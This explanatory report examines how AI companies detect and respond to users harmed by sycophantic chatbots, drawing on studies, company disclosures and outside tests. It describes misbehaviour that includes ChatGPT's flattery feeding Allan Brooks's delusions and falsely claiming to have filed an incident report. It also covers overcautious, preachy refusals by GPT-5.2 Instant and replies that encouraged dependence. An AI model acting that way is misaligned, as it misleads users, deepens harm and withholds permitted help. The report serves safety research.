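*Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations from Ash, a mental health support chatbot app. The researchers gave a random sample of 600 to clinicians, who could not see the automatic systems' decisions. The clinicians recorded whether each conversation involved suicide or self-harm and whether the app had offered crisis resources. The researchers used the "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the rate of missed cases. If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of *n*, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, the limit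 is 0.5%.

That limit is informative for an app whose users often discuss distress, but it would be of little use for a general assistant. If 0.15% of an assistant's conversations involved suicidal planning, a random sample of 600 would contain about one. A detector that never flagged anything could easily pass the test. To show that a detector missed no more than a tenth of those cases, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random conversations and find no misses. Reading that many private conversations would be expensive and intrusive.

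### Judging the assistant's replies instead

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by judging its assistant rather than its users. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight risky behaviours in an assistant's replies. The assistant might claim to be conscious, or to have emotions, a body or a human past. It might ask the user to stay for its own sake, present itself as a substitute for human company, or help someone spy on a partner. Only the eighth, promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence, is close to sycophancy.

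Their best detector has two stages. First, a classifier that uses little compute converts each reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and calculates a score for each behaviour. The researchers set the cut-offs low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases during development. A language model then checks only the replies that score above a cut-off, three times each, and the detector flags a behaviour if at least two checks confirm it.

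On test replies that a person had labelled, precision averaged 86% and recall 76% across the eight behaviours. Using a language model to judge every reply gave a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%, but this required nearly four times as many judgements. The first stage therefore saved a lot of computing and reduced recall only slightly.

The test replies came from conversations designed to provoke the behaviours, and the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many positive examples. They also tried the detector on three sets of real conversations:

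- *DelusionEval*, the test built from harmed users' chats. People confirmed 97% of the detector's flags on a small public set of 177 replies. In a larger set of 6,237 replies, it flagged 15%, but nobody checked those flags.
- Conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. People checked a sample of flags, and the estimated precision was 76%, with a wide margin of error. For the first stage alone it was 38%.
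- WildChat, a broad collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. The detector flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies. Nobody measured its precision here, although this is the set most like an assistant's everyday traffic.

The WildChat figure may be unreliable. The two-stage detector flags only replies that its language model confirms, yet a language model working alone flagged just 0.4% of the same replies, so at least one of the two figures looks wrong.

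Role-play also made these results harder to interpret. The language model working alone flagged 27% of Replika's replies as claiming a physical body, largely because the chatbot narrated actions such as hugs. It is unclear whether those flags were mistakes, because a lonely user may take a narrated hug more seriously than a user who is writing a story.

Flags also came in clusters. In the *DelusionEval* conversations, a reply that followed a flagged one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. Mehta and colleagues found similar persistence using a statistical model of how earlier messages predict later ones. The largest accumulated influence in their logs was the effect of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later messages. This pattern is predictive and does not prove cause, but it suggests that a run of bad replies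 deserves more attention than a single one.

Nobody has yet shown that such runs predict harm to the user. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that companies should not use flags to judge particular users or conversations. Their detectors are better suited to measuring how much risky behaviour an assistant produces, which a company needs to know for a population-wide strategy.

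Judging replies also eases the base-rate problem, because bad replies are much more common than users in crisis. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's personal guidance conversations. At that base rate, a detector with the same 88% recall and 98% specificity would have a precision of about 81%, compared with 3% for detecting users with signs of psychosis or mania.

#### When the same reply is safe for one user and harmful to another

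A detector given only the assistant's reply will miss harm that depends on who the user is. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested how well detectors identify assistants that exploit a customer's vulnerability, such as a lack of knowledge. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message.

The gain was much larger than this modest average for the 4,226 replies whose correct label depended on which customer message came before. On these, a detector that saw only the reply did no better than chance, while one that saw both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. Even with both, the detector missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers.

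Sycophancy often depends on context. "You should trust your instincts" may be fair encouragement before a job interview but dangerous advice to someone who thinks their family is poisoning them. A company can monitor general flattery from the assistant's replies alone, but it has to read users' messages to recognise the most dangerous cases.

### What medicine has learned from predicting suicide

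Doctors have used questionnaires to estimate patients' suicide risk for about 50 years, and researchers have more recently used statistical models based on medical records. These efforts are the closest available test of whether anyone can predict a rare, severe psychological harm.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had good overall accuracy (0.80 or higher), but for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for use in health systems.

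Models are better at predicting suicide attempts than suicide deaths, which are less common. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model that scored patients' risk after each visit. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Most patients with those scores still did not attempt suicide. Within 90 days, 5.4% of them had attempted it and 0.26% had died by it.

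More data may not make identification much more accurate. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a simple model with a combination of models that used much more detail about when events in a patient's history occurred. When each flagged the top 1% of visits to mental health specialists, the extra detail raised recall from 16% to 18% and precision from 10.4% to 11.1%. An AI company might do better because it has a different kind of data, including users' own words, but it shouldn't assume that longer chat histories will make its predictions accurate enough.

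#### Two recent reviews disagree

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and found that the models were no better than the old questionnaires. They judged the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. They also explain that some published results look better than they should because researchers often test a model on equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which sets the base rate at 50%. Precision is high in such a test but falls sharply in a real clinic, where far fewer people harm themselves. The same caution applies to the 94% precision of the delusion classifier.

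Spittal and colleagues calculated how one hypothetical model would perform in groups with different base rates of self-harm. The model was ten times as likely to flag someone who would go on to harm themselves as someone who would not.

| Outcome over one year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
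| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They recommend assessing the needs of everyone treated in hospital for self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare, without sorting them by predicted risk. Similarly, an assistant could respond carefully to anyone who mentions suicide, without first estimating how likely that person is to act.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new groups of patients. They point out that clinicians who allocate scarce treatment already judge risk, and some argue that a tested model would make those judgements more consistent. But only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on new patients, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias.

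The reviews disagree partly because Seyedsalehi and colleagues examined whether a model ranks patients correctly and estimates their risk accurately, while Spittal and colleagues examined whether a "high risk" label picks out the people who will be harmed. A model can rank patients and estimate their risk well even if its "high risk" label is a poor guide to who will be harmed. The label's accuracy matters more for a company that intends to restrict individual users' accounts.

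### Can an imprecise flag still be useful?

Since 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme has used a prediction model to score millions of patients for suicide risk every month. It flags the 0.1% at highest risk in each area. For each flagged patient, a coordinator notifies the clinician, who reviews the treatment plan and tries to contact the patient.

REACH VET's flags are very imprecise. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide. The model flagged about 6,300 patients, of whom three or four died by suicide within 30 days. Its precision was 0.05%, and 98% of the suicides were among patients it had not flagged.

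The low precision is partly unavoidable. The programme flags about 35 times as many people as die by suicide in a month, so even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2.8%. Counting attempts as well as deaths raises precision to 5.2%, though 85.5% of cases were still among unflagged patients.

Despite this, flagged patients seem to have benefited. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared them with similar patients from before the programme began, and used patients just below the cut-off for flagging to account for other changes over time. Being flagged was associated with a 5 percentage point fall in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt. Flagged patients were also more likely to get a new safety plan and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

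REACH VET has not been shown to save lives. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, found no association between the programme and suicide deaths over two years. The estimated death rate was 0.92 times what it would have been without the programme (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), which is consistent with either a useful reduction or an increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. The finding on attempts is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because patients flagged during a bad period tend to improve anyway and the comparison groups may not fully correct for this.

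REACH VET can tolerate so many false alarms because a mistaken flag usually leads to nothing worse than a review and a phone call. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated how precise a flag must be to justify different responses. A safety plan with follow-up calls, assumed to cut suicide attempts by 17%, was worthwhile if about 1% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year. Cognitive behavioural therapy cost over ten times as much but was assumed to cut attempts by 53%, so the threshold was only about 2%.

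By that standard, a precision of 3% may still be useful. A company might reasonably respond to such a flag by making the assistant's next reply more careful, if that reply helps people in danger and does little harm to the other 97% of flagged users. Locking an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. However, Ross and colleagues could rely on trials of the treatments they modelled, and a company would need similar evidence for its own response.

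### Predicting a user's age

Age is easier to predict than a crisis in two respects. It has a definite right answer, so a company can check its predictions against users whose age it has verified. Minors are also far more common than people with psychosis, so a low base rate is less of a problem.

Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users are under 18, and that an age detector has the same 88% recall and 98% specificity as before. Of every million users, it would correctly flag 88,000 minors and wrongly flag 18,000 adults, a precision of 83%.

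With 800 million users, even a detector as precise as this one would treat 9.6 million minors as adults and 14.4 million adults as minors. The errors would probably cluster around the cut-off, because 17-year-olds write much like 18-year-olds. An overall accuracy figure that includes many 40-year-olds would therefore make the detector look better than it is at classifying users near the cut-off. Some minors would also have a reason to pretend to be older.

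Even perfect age prediction would identify only one group of users at risk, minors. The American patients whose records suggested AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, and the few people in Moore and colleagues' study who gave their age were between 30 and 55. A mode for minors would not have protected most of these people.

### Users who show no sign before harm begins

A detector can't identify at-risk people who show no sign of risk, and such people are common in medicine. Ross and colleagues note that fewer than half of the people who die by suicide in the United States had a previously identified mental health condition, and that only a third saw a mental health specialist in their last year. Prediction models don't seem to solve this problem, judging by the title of one study, *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors*.

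These are only analogies, and it isn't known how many people harmed by sycophantic assistants gave any earlier sign. But a delusional spiral can begin with an ordinary question about physics or philosophy, and by the time the user's messages look delusional, the belief may already be hard to shift. Detecting the spiral at that stage will count as a success in a test of messages, even if it comes too late to prevent the harm.

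In the earlier comparison between a targeted measure and a 20% cut in harm for everyone, the company had to find more than 87% of the high-risk group in time if each member had a 2% risk of serious harm, or more than 37% if each had a 10% risk. A detector with 88% recall would just meet the higher requirement. If half of the people harmed showed no sign until too late, the same detector would find only 44% of them in time. That would still be enough at a 10% risk, but only about half of what the company needed at a 2% risk.

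## What do assistants do for users flagged as at risk, and does it help?

Flagging an at-risk user prevents harm only if the company then does something that works. The earlier comparison assumed that a targeted measure prevents 80% of the harm among the people it reaches, but no developer seems to have published a real figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what happens after a user is flagged and how well their assistants' replies score.

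### What happens after a flag

| Measure | Company | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | OpenAI | A sensitive conversation with another model | A safer model takes over |
| Crisis banner | Anthropic | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Claude.ai displays links to helplines |
| Safety summary | OpenAI | Warning signs in an earlier conversation | ChatGPT gets a short note about them |
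| Teenage mode | OpenAI | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Stricter rules apply |
| Parental alert | OpenAI | Signs of danger on a linked teenager's account | A parent gets a message |
| Trusted Contact | OpenAI | Signs of serious self-harm risk in an adult who has signed up | Someone the user chose gets a message |
| Account closure | Anthropic | Signs that a user is under 18 | Anthropic disables the account if it confirms this |

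OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. Users don't have to do anything, but the new model has to continue a conversation that another model has already shaped. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of Anthropic's tests of this kind, so switching models late in a delusional spiral may help little.

The crisis banner on Claude.ai depends on a classifier, a small model that scans conversations as they happen for suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. The banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local services. Anthropic gets these from ThroughLine, which keeps a verified list covering more than 170 countries. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake loses very little. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give helpline numbers in its replies.

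Safety summaries deal with danger that is visible only across several conversations. A question about medicine doses looks harmless unless the same person wrote yesterday that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes these summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest something safer.

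OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a longer process.

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

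Human review should prevent many false alarms, but it needs enough staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Trusted Contact protects only people who sign up before a crisis and have somebody to nominate, which leaves out the most isolated users.

Staff at OpenAI also review conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others. They can ban the account, and they may call the police if the threat is imminent. In August 2025 OpenAI was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

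The measures that bring in another person cover self-harm, violence and, for teenagers, eating disorders. They grew out of work on suicide prevention and are rather badly suited to delusional spirals, the harm most closely tied to sycophancy. For example, a user who falsely believes they have overturned physics may get a more careful reply, but none of these measures will alert anyone else.

### Are the replies better?

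In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and guide people towards professional help. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies. OpenAI then measured how often the model gave undesired replies, meaning those that didn't fully comply with the company's guidelines.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in recent use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Compliant replies in automated tests, August and October |
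|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement than the automated grading. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, or by about 89%. The clinicians, who also rated difficult conversations, found a reduction of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described as worse than August's GPT-5.

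Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI built the tests. OpenAI based the new ones on cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the August model was likely to score low. On two older tests about self-harm, failures fell by 47% and 44%, much closer to the clinicians' figures. A cut of 40% to 50% on difficult conversations is therefore more plausible than one of 89%.

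The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the ratings are informative but still open to considerable dispute. Platformer also notes that there is little agreement on what a developer should do when someone expresses delusions or thoughts of self-harm.

An outside test of GPT-5 was less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 53% of them and GPT-4o to 43%, according to Quinn. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but the test does not support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor.

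In Anthropic's tests, its models did worse in longer conversations than on single messages. When a single message showed clear risk, Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations with several exchanges, Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time and Opus 4.1 56%. Testing only single messages would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

Safety summaries also improved replies in OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, did 39% better on suicide and self-harm and 52% better on harm to others in tests across separate conversations. Related training to use context within one long conversation improved results by 50% on suicide and self-harm and 16% on harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93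 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and errors matter because the summaries change how ChatGPT treats someone. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, so the summaries seem to have little downside for other users.

#### Georgetown's criticism

Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique by three former federal officials and policy researchers, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine. They object that OpenAI didn't explain why it measured some problems but not others, such as substance abuse, and didn't describe its methods in detail. They also question how independent the clinicians were, and whether OpenAI would follow their advice when it conflicted with making money.

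Their most important complaint is that OpenAI did not commit to publishing the figures regularly and warned that later ones might not be comparable. Outsiders need the same measurements over several years to tell whether harm is falling, as epidemiologists do with blood pressure. A single comparison with an older model can't show this, even if it is accurate.

But even if independent auditors confirmed all of OpenAI's figures, they still wouldn't know whether anyone was better off, because the figures only measure what ChatGPT wrote. A user may ignore an excellent reply, or phone a friend despite a clumsy one.

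### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate mode for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. In this mode, ChatGPT is supposed to avoid romantic talk, avoid making teenagers emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts.

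Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* offers an unusual before-and-after comparison. The organisation, which assesses technology for families, had spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts before the new mode arrived in August 2026, and it repeated the tests afterwards. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, and child psychiatrists had decided in advance which ones called for a crisis resource.

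ChatGPT's new teen mode refused explicit sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when a crisis resource was warranted, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). The mode was also supposed to reduce friend-like talk, but when a tester wrote that friends had complained about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

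OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't show that the teenage mode caused the decline. Common Sense Media also didn't measure how consistently its reviewers scored the replies. Still, the results show little sign of the stronger protection that OpenAI had promised for teenagers in crisis.

#### Missing alerts

To see what would trigger a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in explicit danger. One pretended to be a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

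OpenAI later told Common Sense Media that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This explains some of the failures, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. The wider tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. One alert arrived three days after the first serious disclosure.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is. Another possible explanation is that each alarming message has only a small chance of setting off an alert, so an account that has sent hundreds of them is much more likely to produce one. Either way, a parent could easily miss a child's first disclosure.

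Other teenagers never reach the mode. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in adult mode throughout the week-long test.

A second group found similar problems in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. Parental alerts failed in almost all cases. The testers focused on dangerous subjects, so 41% is not the rate a typical child would encounter.

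Faster alerts are possible, at least on a smaller service. Common Sense Media found that mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 2025. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of math and that the fate of the world depended on his actions. The episode lasted around three weeks, until another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him let go of these beliefs, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

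Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the million-word transcript with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT and released publicly. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was special, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

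Adler ran these tools after the conversation, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was using them at the time. Either OpenAI was using them and the flags didn't stop the spiral, or it had built a suitable tool and left it unused. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

The high percentages don't prove that OpenAI could have picked Brooks out from other users, because the same classifiers might also flag many replies in harmless conversations. But OpenAI could have responded to a long run of flattering replies without judging whether Brooks was at risk, either by correcting the assistant or, as Adler recommends, by nudging the user to start a new chat.

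Once Brooks realised what had happened, he also told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that the case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident", but it had no way to request a review.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcript. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Few automatic detectors could be as precise as a user's own report of harm, yet OpenAI had no working way to get his report to someone who would act on it.

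OpenAI told Nolan that these conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its replies to people in distress. That addresses what ChatGPT said to Brooks, but not what the support team did.

### Do these measures change what users do?

No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot's crisis banner, referral, rerouting or contact alert changes what users do next. OpenAI and Anthropic describe these measures but give no follow-up data, such as how many people call a helpline after seeing a banner, how many trusted contacts get in touch, or whether rerouting shortens a delusional episode.

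The nearest evidence comes from other fields. The REACH VET programme for veterans and the phone calls to heavy gamblers in Norway both seem to have helped, but in each case a person contacted those at risk. A banner leaves the next step to someone in distress, and Platformer points out that such messages are easy to ignore. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to reach a mental health expert or an emergency contact.

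Alerts are therefore more promising than banners if they arrive, but they can also do harm. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. For a child in that position, even an accurate alert might make things worse. Tests that grade only the chatbot's behaviour can't show how often this would happen.

A company could learn a lot without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly show flagged users one of two banners and, with the helplines' cooperation, compare how many people in each group contacted a helpline. It could also introduce a new safeguard to some accounts before others and compare the two groups in the meantime. OpenAI released its teenage mode gradually, so it may already have had a chance to do this.

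Effects on suicide would be much harder to measure, since even REACH VET had too few patients to show whether it prevented deaths. ChatGPT probably has far more users in danger, so OpenAI might find enough participants. The main obstacle is that OpenAI usually doesn't know what happens to people after they close the app.

### What the law requires

California's main law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. That definition probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, but it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

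Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A child who registers as an adult may therefore not get these protections. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

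From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports will show how often chatbots display a helpline number, but not whether anyone called it or found it useful.

California added protections for children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Like most of SB 243, these protections follow the high-risk strategy.

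SB 243's main rule for all users is that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI if a user might reasonably take it for a human. The law does not mention sycophancy or delusions, and no law seems to require companies to make their assistants less sycophantic for everyone. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but that ban would be difficult to apply to everyday flattery.

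Courts could still put some pressure on companies. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. A ruling against OpenAI might make companies more careful about what they promise, though they could respond by promising less.

The Georgetown Law proposals would go further towards protecting all users. They include independent audits, sycophancy test results published before each release, notices to users who have been exposed to harmful sycophancy, and recalls of chatbots whose makers can't control the problem. Such rules would be harder to write than a duty to display a helpline number, because legislators would have to decide how much agreement is too much, and researchers have not yet settled on a definition of sycophancy.

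## What does each strategy cost, and who pays?

Both strategies cost money, and both can make the assistant worse for some users. A population-wide change puts a small burden on every user, while a high-risk measure puts a larger one on the people it flags. To find those people, the company has to examine everyone's conversations.

| Cost | Population-wide strategy | High-risk strategy |
|---|---|---|
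| Development and computing | Retraining and testing each new model | Building a detector, running it on every conversation and paying staff to review flags |
| Quality of service | Every user may get colder or more argumentative replies | Flagged users get different replies, another model or restrictions |
| Errors | The assistant disputes things users have got right | The detector flags people who are well and misses people in danger |
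| Privacy | Little extra, apart from conversations used in testing | The company scans private conversations and may infer who is ill |

### Development and computing

Changing a model's manner can be cheap. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made four open models noticeably warmer using 3,667 rewritten replies and two or three high-end chips. A commercial developer spends far more because it has to test for side effects and repeat the work with every new model. But after training, a frank reply costs about as much to produce as a flattering one.

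A detector uses computing power whenever anyone uses the assistant. If a language model made every check in the detector that Akpinar and colleagues built, it would check each reply three times for each of eight behaviours, or 24 million checks for a million replies. The detector's first stage, which uses little computing power, removed 97.1% of the checks on the WildChat conversations. At that rate, about 700,000 of the 24 million would remain.

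Human review is probably the larger expense. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of 800 million weekly users, as the delusion classifier might, staff would have to review 16 million false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 67,000 full-time reviewers. A company therefore has to let software respond to most flagged users, or flag far fewer people and miss more of those in danger.

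### Warmth and accuracy

A developer may have to make an assistant less friendly to make it franker. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether friendliness and frankness are linked. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

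The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a false belief. Warmth training therefore added the most errors for people who were unhappy or already mistaken, who are probably more at risk than the average user.

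Retraining alone didn't cause the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

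The link between warmth and error may be weaker in commercial assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues used a simpler training method than large developers do, and when they instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the effect was smaller and less consistent. They don't claim that every way of adding warmth leads to more errors. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they haven't tested this.

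Users seem to mind losing warmth. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, people found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, and less trustworthy than the default. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people preferred sycophantic replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic assistant over neutral and challenging ones.

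But Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the two sycophantic versions higher than the default. A company might therefore lose approval by making such a model franker, but gain little by making it more flattering. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. For this task, at least, frankness seems to have made the feedback less enjoyable without making the emails worse.

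### Assistants that push back too much

An assistant that never changes its answer doesn't help users who are right to disagree with it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished between cases where a user merely insists that a correct answer is wrong and cases where the model has made a mistake and receives evidence of the right answer. A good assistant should change its answer only in the second case.

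Training small open models to resist pressure often made them less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking test, one version of Llama abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often after the training, but it also accepted genuine corrections 49 to 54 points less often. Ma and colleagues then trained models on both skills at once. This helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test, the two skills still didn't improve together.

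*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in leading models. Those that gave way to users less also tended to revise their answers less in light of other information. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation, that some tests cut the model's reasoning short. When models could not finish reasoning, yielding to bad objections and accepting good ones rose and fell together. When they had more room to reason, the two no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect. The trade-off is therefore probably milder in assistants that reason at length, but a developer should still measure both behaviours before concluding that a fix has worked.

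Rewriting the default instructions can backfire too. *SWAY* (2026) found that an instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more. The same kind of instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrect, disagreeing with users more than they would have without it. Anthropic has also acknowledged that the pushback it trained into Haiku 4.5 can feel excessive.

Ordinary ChatGPT users have had a related problem. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admits that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be preachy, refuse questions it could safely answer, and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring them that they weren't broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people who only wanted information felt "infantilized" when told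 to take a breath, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI toned this down in the next model, though one user complained in a forum post, also titled *GPT-5.3 Instant*, that the new model still judged their reasoning after misreading what they wrote. It isn't clear that efforts to reduce sycophancy caused any of this. Telling a stranger that they aren't broken is a kind of unrequested validation, so the same sentence can be both condescending and sycophantic.

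### The loss of GPT-4o

Some people feel strongly about a model's manner, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

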